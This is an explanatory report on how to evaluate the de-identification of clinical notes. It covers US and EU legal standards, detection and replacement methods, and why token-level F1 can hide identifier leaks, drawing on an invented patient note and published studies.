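# Evaluating De-identification of Patient Text Beyond Token-Level F1

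## What de-identification of patient text has to achieve

De-identifying patient text means removing or replacing the words in a clinical note that could show whose note it is. Hospitals do this so that researchers and software developers can work with discharge letters, nursing notes and imaging reports without learning who the patients are. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, point out that some information in mental health, pathology and imaging exists only as free text. A hospital that shares no text limits research in those specialties.

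The following note is invented. MRN stands for medical record number, RMC is what the staff call the hospital, and Erdheim-Chester disease is a very rare disorder.

> Maria Delgado, 67-year-old woman, MRN 4482913, admitted 14 March 2025 from Millbrook with fever and back pain. Retired superintendent of the Millbrook schools. Erdheim-Chester disease since 2019. Old records: Dayton, OH, 5/97. Call daughter Ana on 555-0142. Seen by Dr. Okafor, RMC East Tower, pager 4471. Started ceftriaxone.

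Under Safe Harbor, the more mechanical of the two tests in US privacy law, the words sort as follows.

| Words in the note | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Delgado; Ana | Must go | Names of the patient and a relative |
| 4482913; 555-0142 | Must go | Record number and telephone number |
| 14 March | Must go | Day and month of admission; the year may stay |
| Millbrook (twice) | Must go | Place smaller than a state |
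| 67; woman; 2019; fever and back pain; ceftriaxone | May stay | Age under 90, sex, a bare year, clinical content |
| Retired superintendent; Erdheim-Chester disease; Dayton, OH; 5/97; Dr. Okafor; RMC East Tower; pager 4471 | Doubtful | Depends on context, or on how one reads the rule |

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the privacy rule made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* defines protected health information (PHI) as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. The whole note is PHI by that definition. People who build de-identification systems use the term more narrowly, for only the identifying words, and the rest of this report does the same.

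A direct identifier can single out a person alone. In the note, these are the patient's full name, her record number and her daughter's telephone number. A quasi-identifier can do so only in combination with other details. Many women are 67, and many people live in Millbrook, but few 67-year-old women from Millbrook entered this hospital on 14 March 2025, and probably only one of them has Erdheim-Chester disease. Less precise details single out far fewer people. HHS cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over half of US residents, whereas the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04%. Whether a detail is a direct identifier or a quasi-identifier also depends on context. "Retired superintendent of the Millbrook schools" is formally an occupation, but in Millbrook it may identify someone as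 well as a name would.

### The two US tests

A hospital can meet the US de-identification standard through either Safe Harbor or Expert Determination. Both methods appear in paragraph (b) of *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, which is section 164.514 in title 45 of the federal regulations (eCFR).

Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove 18 categories of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. These include names, places smaller than a state, dates more specific than a year, ages over 89, telephone and fax numbers, email addresses, and Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers. The list also covers vehicle and device identifiers, web and IP addresses, biometric identifiers, full-face photographs, and "any other unique identifying number,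 characteristic, or code". The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Parts of identifiers, such as patient initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number, must also be removed. HHS applies the list to free text in the same way as to database fields, provided that the identifier is recognizable as one.

That proviso covers some of the doubtful words. HHS concludes that the stand-alone phrase "Newark, NJ" may stay in an intake note, since it might be the patient's address, the site of a car accident or something else. "Dayton, OH" is similar, although the words "old records" suggest that it most likely refers to an earlier hospital. HHS also uses "5/97" as an example of text that could be a date or a ratio. If it means May 1997, the month must be removed. Dr. Okafor's name may stay, because Safe Harbor doesn't explicitly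 require removing the names of providers or hospital staff.

Opinions differ more about building names and pager numbers. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) studied cancer notes at Texas Children's Hospital and argue that hospital abbreviations, building names and internal codes fall under the closing catch-all category. They reason that a named specialty facility, a rare diagnosis and a service date can together identify a child even after every ordinary identifier has been removed. They also had their systems remove pager numbers and staff names, although removing staff names goes beyond the HHS minimum. A hospital has to settle such questions before it measures performance, because it can't score how a system handles "East Tower" until someone decides whether the name should be removed.

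To meet Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove the listed items and also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient, alone or in combination with other information. HHS takes actual knowledge to mean clear and direct knowledge. Its examples include a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university and a press-reported birth of unusually many children at once. Similarly, a hospital that knows the Millbrook superintendent is a local figure should delete the phrase. Having read studies about re-identification in general does not count as actual knowledge.

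Expert Determination relies on an expert's assessment of risk rather than a list of identifiers to remove. A person with appropriate knowledge of statistical and scientific methods must determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. HHS prescribes no degree for the expert, no method and no numerical threshold, but it says experts commonly consider whether a detail stays constant for the patient, whether outside sources record it next to a name, and how far it distinguishes one person from others. A birth date ranks high on all three, while a blood glucose reading changes over time and is rarely recorded next to a name in outside sources. Some experts put an expiry date on their finding because technology and available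 data change.

Expert Determination can be looser or stricter than Safe Harbor. An expert might let a research team keep the date 14 March if the team needs dates and has no source to match them against. The expert might also delete a rare diagnosis such as Erdheim-Chester disease, which is not on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers. Neither route specifies an accuracy score. Safe Harbor requires the removal of recognizable identifiers, while Expert Determination depends on what a recipient could do with the remaining information. HHS acknowledges that both leave a very small risk of identification.

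In EU law, pseudonymised data, which someone can link back to a person using additional information such as a lookup table, remain personal data, according to a European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) summary of its guidance. Anonymised data fall outside the law because the likelihood of identifying anyone by means a holder is reasonably likely to use is insignificant. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the board put out for consultation in July 2026, the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another.

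### How systems find and replace identifiers

The oldest approach uses rules and word lists. A rule describes the form of an identifier. For example, a rule for three digits, a hyphen and four digits would catch 555-0142. A list of first names would catch Maria and Ana. Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, reviewed 18 systems and found that most used only rules and word lists. Such systems need little or no annotated text and are easy to correct, but their developers have to foresee every form an identifier can take. The systems can miss a date typed as 12.20.2001, or "Cal" for California.

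A trained tagger learns from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. It uses each word and its neighbours to label the word as an identifier or not, so it can recognise "Okafor" after "Dr." even if no list contains the name. Recent taggers are neural networks that developers first train on large amounts of general text. They tend to do worse on notes from a different hospital. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, cites a tagger that found 39% of the names in a set of intensive-care nursing notes from outside its training data, where dictionary tools found 97%.

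Palacios and colleagues asked each large language model to return the entire note with the identifiers replaced. Burkin instead asked for a list of the identifying strings. A program then located them in the note and discarded any that the model had invented or reworded. Lengthening the prompt can be enough to adapt a language model to a hospital. When Palacios and colleagues named four kinds of local identifier in their prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 48 of the 61 institutional identifiers it had previously missed. Data use agreements and hospital policy often forbid sending notes to an outside service. Burkin ran the model on a single workstation, and Palacios and colleagues used a cloud service under a contract that barred the provider from keeping the text.

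Most current systems combine methods. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites a review of 69 studies in which machine learning and hybrids of learning and rules were the most common designs, while purely rule-based systems were becoming rare. Burkin's toolkit combines patterns, a tagger and a language model, and removes anything that any of them flags. During development, on nursing notes with 844 annotated identifiers, the patterns alone found 25.7% of the identifiers, the tagger 87.0% and the language model 95.6%. The tagger and the language model together found 98.7%, but about 43% of the pieces of text they flagged were not identifiers, compared with about 12% for the language model alone. Removing such text, called over-redaction, can delete clinical content.

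De-identification requires replacing PHI as well as detecting it, but some products only detect it. According to *Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training* (2025), Amazon's medical text service detected eight types of PHI and left the replacement to the customer, while Microsoft's detected 27 and could also replace them with invented values.

De-identification systems replace identifiers with either placeholders or surrogates. A placeholder is a neutral tag, so the invented note would begin "[NAME], 67-year-old woman, MRN [ID], admitted [DATE] from [LOCATION]". A surrogate is a realistic invented value, so the same note would begin "Helen Novak, 67-year-old woman, MRN 7150386, admitted 2 May 2025 from Ashby". Surrogates take more work because they have to stay consistent. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) built the *SHIELD* collection from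 real Stanford notes. They shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, to preserve the time between events, and encrypted record numbers while keeping their length and format. A note with surrogates reads like an ordinary note, and a real name that the system missed may pass for an invented one.

### How people make a reference annotation

Evaluators compare each system's output with a sample of notes in which someone has marked the identifiers. This sample is the reference annotation, often called the gold standard. For SHIELD, a language model first proposed identifiers in 1,394 notes. Two people from a pool of 12 trained annotators then reviewed each note independently. Posada and colleagues accepted the marking where the two agreed completely, and a senior annotator decided the rest. After the team deleted 13 duplicates, 1,381 notes remained, with 10,229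 identifiers in nine categories.

At Texas Children's Hospital, three annotators marked 100 notes and resolved their questions with an oncologist and regulatory staff. They worked towards consensus, so there is no figure for how often they would have agreed independently. Burkin built one of his test sets without new human annotation, by filling the blanks in already de-identified discharge summaries with invented names and dates. The reference for that set therefore includes only what the original de-identification had found.

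A reference annotation also has to settle doubtful cases, and different teams settle them differently. The SHIELD annotators marked all ages, whereas Burkin follows Safe Harbor and does not count ages under 90. Deleting "67" from the invented note would therefore count as correct under the first scheme and as an error under the second, although the patient is equally safe in both. Annotators also overlook identifiers, which makes the scores less reliable.

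### Who receives the notes

HHS warns that a level of risk acceptable for a data set in one environment may not be acceptable for the same data set in another. Data sets are commonly released to the public, to credentialed researchers, or to staff within one hospital.

Publicly released notes have to resist re-identification by any reader. The EDPB recounts a comparable case at the EU's Court of Justice, which concerned a press release. Because the text was by its nature meant for journalists, the test for identifiability had to include investigative journalists with better than average research skills. US law doesn't restrict further use of notes that meet either HIPAA test, and a hospital has no practical way to recall a file that strangers have copied, so nearly all the protection for public notes has to come from the text itself.

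Credentialed researchers can get access to patient text under conditions. The repository PhysioNet distributes hospital notes to approved users this way. In the UK, accredited researchers use health data inside secure data environments, where they usually have to report any identifier they find. Ford and colleagues judge the risk of re-identification from de-identified text in such environments to be very low. That judgement covers the text and the controls together, so it does not apply to the same text on a public website. US law has a similar arrangement called the limited data set. The hospital strips 16 types of direct identifier but may leave towns, ZIP codes and dates, and the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact anyone. Millbrook and 14 March could stay in the note on those terms, though the note would still legally be PHI. The EDPB accepts contracts only as a complement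 to technical measures, since the parties can revise or ignore them.

Release within one hospital is the safest in some respects, because the readers are few and the hospital controls their accounts. But those readers may know far more about the patients than strangers do. HHS describes a hospital researcher who could recognise a relative's case from the sequence of operations and the patient's age and sex. A nurse who grew up in Millbrook could identify the patient from the words "retired superintendent" alone.

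The same de-identified text can be adequate for one group of readers and unsafe for another. A hospital that receives a request for de-identified notes therefore has to decide what evidence would justify releasing those notes to those recipients.

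## What token-level F1 measures and why a high score can hide leaks

Developers usually cite a score called F1 as evidence that a de-identification system works. To calculate token-level F1, an evaluator compares the system's output with the reference annotation one token (roughly a word or number) at a time and places each token in one of four groups.

| | System removed it | System left it in |
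|---|---|---|
| Identifier | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a leak |
| Not an identifier | False positive (FP), over-redaction | True negative (TN) |

Three measures follow from the counts:

- Precision: P = TP / (TP + FP), the share of removed tokens that really were identifiers.
- Recall: R = TP / (TP + FN), the share of identifier tokens that the system removed.
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

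F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. For a system with precision 1.0 and recall 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.6 but F1 is 0.33.

If the hospital decides that all the doubtful words in the invented note about Maria Delgado may stay, nine tokens must be removed: Maria, Delgado, 4482913, 14, March, Millbrook (twice), Ana and 555-0142. A system that removes eight of them and also deletes "ceftriaxone" has eight true positives, one false positive and one false negative, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 8/9, or 0.89.

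F1 is the β = 1 case of Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where a larger β gives recall more weight. With β = 2, the score is F2 = 5PR / (4P + R), or 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP) in terms of counts. In the count form, each leaked token (FN) has four times the weight of a wrongly deleted one (FP), although people usually describe F2 as weighting recall twice as much as precision.

These formulas all deliberately leave out true negatives. Most words in a note are not identifiers, so a measure that gives credit for leaving them alone is high for almost any system. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested several systems on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database, after filling the placeholders with invented identifiers. An adapted version of Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, had an accuracy (the share of all tokens it handled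 correctly) of 0.98 even though it missed a quarter of the identifier tokens.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a token that the system only partly removed. Aghakasiri and colleagues counted any change to an identifier token as a success. When they required the system to catch every character, recall on the same summaries fell from 0.94 to 0.78 for one combination, Presidio plus a neural tagger called ClinicalBERT.

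### How F1 became the usual score

De-identification borrowed F1 from an older task, finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification* (Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits, 2007) describes the first shared task on de-identification, which the US research project i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) organised in 2006. Seven teams submitted sixteen sets of results on 220 discharge summaries, in which the organisers had replaced the real identifiers with surrogates. The organisers accepted that recall generally matters more than precision in this work, but nobody had established how much more. They therefore weighted the two equally and ranked the systems by the resulting F1, with the best scoring above 98%.

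Uzuner and colleagues ended by asking whether health policy makers could rely on such performance to release notes without undue risk to patients. Hirschman and Aberdeen (2010) replied in *Measuring Risk and Information Preservation* that the existing scores could not answer this question. Precision and recall measure how well a program labels words, not how likely a reader is to identify someone or how much useful information is left.

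F1 still remained the standard. For the 2014 i2b2 task, the organisers released 1,304 records of 296 patients, with 28,867 annotated identifiers in 23 categories. The primary measure was again F1, but counted over whole identifiers, according to Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*. Developers kept competing on these records for years. The winning entry had an F1 of 93.6%, and Zhao and colleagues reached 96.76% by combining rules with two kinds of trained tagger. Heider and Meystre (2024), in *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*, found that most earlier studies report precision, recall and F1, and only a few report F2.

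Studies of large language models are less uniform in the measures they report. Aghakasiri and colleagues surveyed this work and found that some studies gave only accuracy, some gave accuracy and F1 without recall, and some gave recall without F1. Even results on the same measure can be hard to reconcile. For GPT-4 without worked examples in the prompt, the survey lists an F1 of 0.99 from Yashwanth and Shettar and 0.58 from Sousa and colleagues, both on i2b2 data. Aghakasiri and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in prompts, scoring and which part of a collection each team used. A hospital can't safely compare F1 scores from different papers, even when the papers name the same test collection.

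### Frequent categories dominate the average

F1 pools all identifiers, so more common categories affect the score more. Of the 11,462 identifiers in the 2014 test set, 4,980 are dates. The table shows the score of an imaginary system that misses one entire category, finds everything else and never deletes an ordinary word. The counts come from Zhao and colleagues.

| Category missed entirely | Identifiers in the test set | Recall | F1 |
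|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 4,980 | 56.6% | 0.72 |
| Doctors' names | 1,912 | 83.3% | 0.91 |
| Patients' names | 879 | 92.3% | 0.96 |
| Medical record numbers | 422 | 96.3% | 0.98 |
| Telephone numbers | 215 | 98.1% | 0.99 |

A system that left every patient's name in the notes would therefore have an F1 of 0.96, equal to the best published result on this collection before Zhao's team improved on it. That system would fail Safe Harbor, yet it would score higher than one that missed only doctors' names, which might comply.

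These counts are of whole identifiers, but counting tokens instead makes little difference. In the 2006 test set, patients' names account for 402 of 7,749 identifier tokens, so a system that missed all of them but made no other errors would still have an F1 of 0.97.

Real systems rarely fail on one category so completely, but their recall varies widely between categories. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) trained a tagger on Stanford notes and tested it on the 2014 collection, where its overall recall on whole identifiers was 77%. It found 85% of dates and 79% of patients' names, but 64% of record and other identification numbers, 56% of telephone numbers and 39% of hospital names. Some of the misses were harmless because the tagger found the identifier but put it in the wrong category, which counted as a miss. The tagger covered 95% of the characters in identifiers, regardless of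 category.

The overall recall of 0.77 is a micro-average, which pools all identifiers before dividing. The macro-average, which averages the recall of each category, was 0.67. A gap like this suggests that the system does worse on rare categories. But the macro-average gives every category equal weight, so seven web addresses counted as much as thousands of dates. Posada and colleagues also report recall for each category separately, which is more informative than either average.

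Patients' names are the category that most needs a separate score. Heider and Meystre ran six freely available systems on four collections of notes, and average recall on names ranged from 48.8% for deid, an older rule-based tool from the PhysioNet repository, to 95.9% for CliniDeID. No system did best across all collections and categories, and they advise against judging systems on a single summary score.

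### High precision can make up for missed identifiers

F1 depends on the sum of missed identifiers and wrongly deleted words, so a system that leaks many identifiers can still score well if it seldom deletes ordinary words. Altalla' and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 discharge summaries, and the survey by Aghakasiri and colleagues reports precision of 0.99, recall of 0.83 and F1 of 0.90. A hypothetical system with precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.95 would have a lower F1, 0.87. In notes with 1,000 identifier tokens, GPT-4 at those rates would leak about 170 and wrongly delete about 8 other tokens. The hypothetical system would leak 50, less than a third as many, and wrongly delete about 240. F2 reverses the order, with 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for the hypothetical system.

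The formula also implies that, in notes with N identifier tokens, one more leak lowers F1 by (N + FP) / TP times as much as one more wrong deletion. This ratio is about 1.2 for the GPT-4 figures and approaches 1 as a system approaches perfection. Under F2, the ratio is (4N + FP) / TP, or about 4.8 for the same figures. Anyone who chooses a system by its F1 therefore treats exposing a patient's surname as about as bad as deleting an ordinary word, usually without having thought about it.

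F1 can also hide missed identifiers in practice. On the MIMIC-III summaries, Aghakasiri and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.81 for Deidentify, an open-source toolkit, and 0.82 for the language model Llama 3.3, but Deidentify missed 23,921 identifier tokens and Llama missed 8,861. On 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists, the system with the higher F1 missed more identifiers. The adapted Presidio scored 0.39 and missed 2,241 identifier tokens, while an adapted ClinicalBERT scored 0.33 and missed 306.

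Those scores are low partly because the team left the details of doctors and clinics out of the reference annotation for the letters, so a system that removed a doctor's name lost precision. When the team counted such details as identifiers on a subset of the letters, the F1 of the adapted ClinicalBERT rose from 0.33 to 0.63, although the patients were no safer.

In *Bilingual Clinical De-Identification in Free-Text Annotations*, Garcia-Isern, Arcas and colleagues had to choose between F1 and recall for Spanish and Catalan notes at Hospital del Mar. Their neural tagger alone had the higher F1, 0.881. Combining it with rules gave the highest recall, 0.875, because the rules caught telephone numbers and exact times that the tagger missed. They preferred the combination because missing a name is worse than removing too much. The difference may be small, but ranking the two systems by F1 would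 have favored the one that leaks more.

### Every leak has the same weight

In the Delgado note, a system that leaves in "Delgado" gets the same score as one that leaves in "March". Yet the surname could let a reader identify the patient, while the month narrows the possibilities only a little because the year would be kept anyway. F2 doesn't fix this, because it changes the weight of leaks relative to wrong deletions but still treats all leaks alike.

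Equal weights can also make a system look worse than it is. McMurry, Fitch and colleagues (2013), in *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling*, trained a program to recognise identifiers partly by their rarity in published medical articles. On the 2006 test set it removed 98% of the identifier tokens, and more than half of those it missed were the word "of" in hospital names. The team reviewed every miss and found no unique identifier left whole. In a few cases, though, the program left a fragment, such as a patient's first name after removing the surname. Recall would have been the same if every missed token had been a surname.

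Hirschman and Aberdeen give the example of a system that removes the main telephone number but leaves the extension. They also describe an error that exposes nothing, in which a system mistakes the surname in "Washington, George" for a place and replaces it with a location tag. If scoring requires the right category, this counts as one recall error and one precision error, even though the surname has been removed.

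### The score does not show how many patients are affected

Suppose a hospital tests a system on 1,000 notes, each about a different patient and each with 20 identifier tokens. The system misses 200 of the 20,000 tokens, so its recall is 99%. Precision, recall and F1 are the same whether it missed one token in each of 200 notes or every token in ten notes, perhaps because those ten came from a department with an unusual template. The first case leaks one identifier token for each of 200 patients, while the second leaks every identifier for ten patients.

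Errors tend to cluster. Aghakasiri and colleagues sorted their notes by length and found that the F1 of three quite different systems fell by 5% to 25% as the notes grew longer. An average over all notes therefore doesn't describe the short or long ones well.

*Protected Health Information filter (Philter)* (Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues, 2020) reports an extreme case of clustering. In 2,000 notes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the system missed six tokens of patients' names. All six belonged to one person, whose six-word name appeared twice in a single note. Philter removed only three of the words each time. The score would have been the same if six patients had each had a surname exposed.

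### Philter, a system built for recall

Philter is the best-known attempt to replace F1 as the target for de-identification. Norgeot and colleagues considered F1 a flawed goal because privacy depends mainly on recall, so they designed the software around recall as the primary measure and F2 as the secondary one.

Most systems remove the identifiers they find and leave the rest of the note alone, but Philter replaces every token with asterisks unless one of its steps has marked it as safe. It first splits the note into tokens and applies 133 patterns for phrases that are probably safe, then 171 patterns for identifiers such as telephone numbers and email addresses. A program that labels parts of speech helps to tell "White" the surname from "white" the colour, and Philter checks the proper nouns against lists of names from the US census and Social Security records. It compares most of the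 remaining undecided words with a list of about 195,000 medical terms and common English words. A misspelled or foreign surname that matches no pattern and no list is therefore removed.

This approach over-redacted text because the part-of-speech program often mistook capitalised words for proper nouns, and because more than 16,000 of the names on the lists are also medical terms or ordinary English words.

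Norgeot and colleagues drew 4,500 notes at random from the more than 70 million at UCSF, developed Philter on 2,500 and tested it on the remaining 2,000. They compared it with PhysioNet's deid and the US National Library of Medicine's Scrubber. The F1 column and the last column below are calculated from their precision and recall.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | Leaks per 10,000 identifier tokens |
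|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet tool | 90.62% | 85.10% | 87.8% | 86.15% | 1,490 |
| Philter | 78.28% | 99.46% | 87.6% | 94.36% | 54 |
| Scrubber | 79.24% | 95.30% | 86.5% | 91.59% | 470 |

By F1, the PhysioNet tool comes first by a hair, with more than 27 times as many leaked tokens as Philter. F2 puts Philter clearly ahead and the PhysioNet tool last. (The F2 formula printed in the Philter paper lacks a pair of brackets, but the reported scores agree with the correct version.)

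F1 sometimes ranks systems in the same order as recall. On the 2014 i2b2 test set, the PhysioNet tool's recall dropped to 69.84% while Philter's was 99.92%, and their F1 scores were 78.5% and 88.0%. But systems that leaked more than Philter had F1 scores above 93%. This comparison is rough because Norgeot's team counted tokens and changed some of the annotations to follow Safe Harbor more closely. They also concede that the developers of those systems had aimed for high F1 and could probably have raised recall had they tried.

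Philter's recall has the other two problems as well. A recall of 99.46% does not show which identifiers remained in the text or whose they were. The team had to go back and read the errors to find that the six missed name tokens belonged to one patient.

### Why recall needs a second measure

The best argument for F1 is that recall alone is easy to game. As Hirschman and Aberdeen point out, a system that deletes the entire note has perfect recall. Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, go further and argue that a removal rate can't be interpreted on its own. Researchers want the notes for their clinical content, and F1 at least penalises a system that destroys it.

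The 2006 test set has 141,372 tokens, of which 5.5% are identifiers. A system that deleted everything would have a recall of 100% but an F1 of only 0.10 and an F2 of 0.22, both low enough to reveal the problem. Heavier weights on recall give less protection against this. McMurry and colleagues used F10, in which recall is ten times as important as precision, and reported 0.98 for a program with a precision of 62%. Deleting every word of the same notes would give an F10 of 0.85. Raising β therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a weight large enough to reflect the harm of a leak also makes the score nearly insensitive to the loss of the text.

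A hospital can avoid the trade-off by reporting recall for leaks and a separate figure for over-redaction. Precision is a poor choice for the second figure because it measures how much of the removed text was identifying, whereas a researcher wants to know how much of the useful text was lost. The counts published by Aghakasiri and colleagues imply that Llama 3.3 wrongly removed 1.7% of the tokens that should have stayed in the MIMIC-III summaries, though its precision of 0.73 could suggest that about a quarter of the clinical content was missing. The adapted ClinicalBERT wrongly removed 19% of such tokens from the referral letters.

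Even this share gives the loss of "the" the same weight as the loss of a drug name. Rorris and colleagues therefore marked clinical items that had to stay unchanged, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values, and found that their system altered 2.82% of them.

Aghakasiri and colleagues instead examined what the systems had wrongly removed. For each of three systems on each of their two collections, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 false positives for changes to clinical meaning, such as the loss of "stop" from "stop smoking". Between 3% and 18% of the false positives had changed clinical content in the referral letters, compared with 50% to 89% in the MIMIC-III summaries. Physicians rated most of these changes as high severity, meaning the lost information could affect diagnosis or treatment.

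Part of the gap between the two collections again comes from the annotation rule. On the letters, many of the wrongly removed words were details of doctors and clinics, whose loss does little clinical harm. Comparing systems also requires the total number of wrong deletions. Llama had the highest share of clinically relevant changes on the letters, 89 of 500, but it made only 2,404 wrong deletions in all, which suggests about 430 such changes. The adapted Deidentify had a share of 22 in 500 but made 18,485 wrong deletions, which suggests about 810. Llama therefore probably did less damage to the letters overall.

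Such reviews take a physician's time, so automating them would help. An existing measure compares the diagnosis codes predicted from a note before and after de-identification. Aghakasiri and colleagues tested it against human judgements on 20 notes and found almost no correlation on the MIMIC-III summaries (0.04) and a negative one on the letters (−0.34). They proposed a replacement in which a language model compares short matching passages from the two versions and flags changes in clinical meaning. Its correlations with the human judgements were higher, at 0.40 and 0.78, but only 8 of the 72 changes it flagged in Llama's output on MIMIC-III summaries were real. For now, it could help a reviewer find passages to read, but its scores are too unreliable to replace the review.

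How much a lost word matters also depends on the research. Norgeot and colleagues suggest measuring the loss directly by running common research tasks on both the original and the de-identified notes and comparing the results. Deleting "ceftriaxone" from the Delgado note would spoil it for a study of antibiotics but might not affect a study of Erdheim-Chester disease.

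## Recall on whole identifiers

A hospital that reports recall separately from over-redaction still has to decide what to count. Token recall counts words, so a six-word address has six times the weight of a surname. Span recall counts each identifier once, whatever its length:

Span recall = annotated identifiers found / all annotated identifiers

Span recall depends on which identifiers count as "found". Systems often remove only part of an identifier, or the identifier and a word next to it, and evaluators have different rules for such cases. Span recall is therefore a family of measures that can give the same output very different scores.

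### One name under seven rules

Suppose a later note calls the invented patient "Mrs Maria Luisa Delgado" and the annotators mark the three names but not the title. System A removes "Maria Luisa" and leaves the surname. System B removes all three names and "Mrs".

| Rule | What it measures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token recall | Share of the three words removed | 0.67 | 1 |
| Any overlap | Whether the system removed any part of the name | 1 | 1 |
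| Exact boundaries | Whether the removed text starts and ends where the annotation does | 0 | 0 |
| 80% overlap | Whether the characters in both spans make up at least 80% of the characters in either | 0 | 1 |
| Full containment | Whether the removed text covers the whole name | 0 | 1 |
| Characters covered | Share of the 17 letters removed | 0.59 | 1 |
| No part survives | Whether every word of the name is absent from the output | 0 | 1 |

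System A exposes the patient's surname but gets full credit if any overlap counts as a match. Requiring exact boundaries gives it the same score as System B, which exposes nothing. Exact matching suits a task such as building a database of names, where an extra "Mrs" is an error, but in de-identification the extra word causes at most a little over-redaction.

Token recall and character coverage give System A partial credit for how much it removed, regardless of how revealing the remaining text is. If System A had left "Maria" instead of "Delgado", its character coverage would have risen to 0.71 only because "Maria" is shorter.

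The 80% rule is a compromise that works badly for short identifiers. If the annotators mark "67" and the system removes "67 Y old", the two spans share two of eight characters, so the age counts as missed. The rule is more lenient for long identifiers, because a system can leave up to a fifth of an address in the text and still pass.

Full containment and "no part survives" usually agree. They differ when a word from the identifier also appears elsewhere in the note, because the second rule searches the whole output. Palacios and colleagues used a rule like the second and counted partly masked identifiers as missed. They note that it can raise false alarms, such as when a patient is called May and the note also mentions the month. The strict rule doesn't always lower the score by much. Rorris and colleagues measured 96.59% for whole identifiers under it and 96.72% for single words.

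Full containment is the most useful of these rules for a release decision because it counts an identifier as found only if the system removed all of that mention. Recall under the any-overlap rule is useful as a second figure, since the difference between the two is the share of identifiers that the system removed only in part. A reviewer can then read the fragments that remain.

### How much the rule changes a real score

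Posada and colleagues scored the output of one system, the default configuration of TIDE 2.0, in several ways.

| Rule | Stanford notes (SHIELD) | 2014 i2b2 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Same category, 80% overlap, annotation conventions not aligned | Not applicable | 0.69 |
| Same category, 80% overlap | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Same category, 50% overlap | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Characters covered, any category | 0.99 | 0.95 |

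The same system's recall on the i2b2 notes ranges from 0.69 to 0.95. The lowest figure is mostly due to differences in annotation. The i2b2 annotators marked only the number in an age and marked each part of an address separately, whereas the Stanford annotators included the unit of age and marked the address as a whole. To reconcile the two conventions, Posada and colleagues extended 1,390 age annotations and merged neighbouring address parts in 950 cases. This raised recall by 0.08 without removing any more characters from the notes. Trimming blank spaces from the ends of the system's spans added 0.03.

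The highest figure shows that 5% of the identifying characters remained, but not whether they made up whole surnames or the ends of many addresses.

*Redact or Keep?* (2026), which studied conversations from education rather than clinical notes, examined how often counting any overlap as a match hides a leak. For every identifier counted as found, it checked whether the system had covered all of it. The paper's own system had fully covered all 12,806 identifiers it found. Two general tools, Presidio and spaCy, had only partly covered 1.7% and 2.0% of theirs. Nearly all the text left uncovered was titles such as "Mr." or pieces of web addresses. The exception was a telephone number from which spaCy had removed "555" and left "987-6543". Counting any overlap was only slightly too generous in that material, but it isn't safe to assume the same of other systems.

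Heider and Meystre found a case where the rule mattered much more. Their framework translates the categories of each system and each collection into a common scheme. An evaluator can then pool all identifiers, sort them into seven broad groups or keep categories close to those of Safe Harbor, and score them by exact boundaries, any overlap or full containment. Under full containment, the PhysioNet tool deid was the worst of their six systems at finding names, but it scored much higher under any overlap. Heider and Meystre conclude that deid notices names reliably but doesn't remove enough of each one, a problem that a hospital would have missed if it saw only the scores for any overlap.

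They also found that most earlier studies don't explain how they matched spans, unless they used the standard script from the 2016 task. Without knowing the matching rule, readers can't tell whether a published recall of 95% means that 5% of identifiers were left completely intact or that 5% were left at least partly intact.

### Why the category label need not match

Shared tasks usually require a system to label an identifier with the right category as well as find it, although a wrong label exposes nothing. For example, replacing the surname "Washington" with a location tag still hides the name. Palacios and colleagues ignore the label, so they count a date replaced with [NAME] as found.

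A system can find many names and still score zero recall if the scoring requires the right category. Posada and colleagues tested six taggers built for general personal data, and all six had a recall of 0.00 on doctors' names in both collections. The taggers had a single category for people, which the scoring treated as "patient", so every doctor's name they found counted as missed. When the team pooled doctors and patients into one category, the same output had a name recall of 0.44 to 0.81 on the Stanford notes.

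An evaluator who ignores the system's labels can still report recall for each category, because the categories come from the reference annotation. For example, recall on patients' names is the share of annotated patients' names that the system removed, whatever label it gave them.

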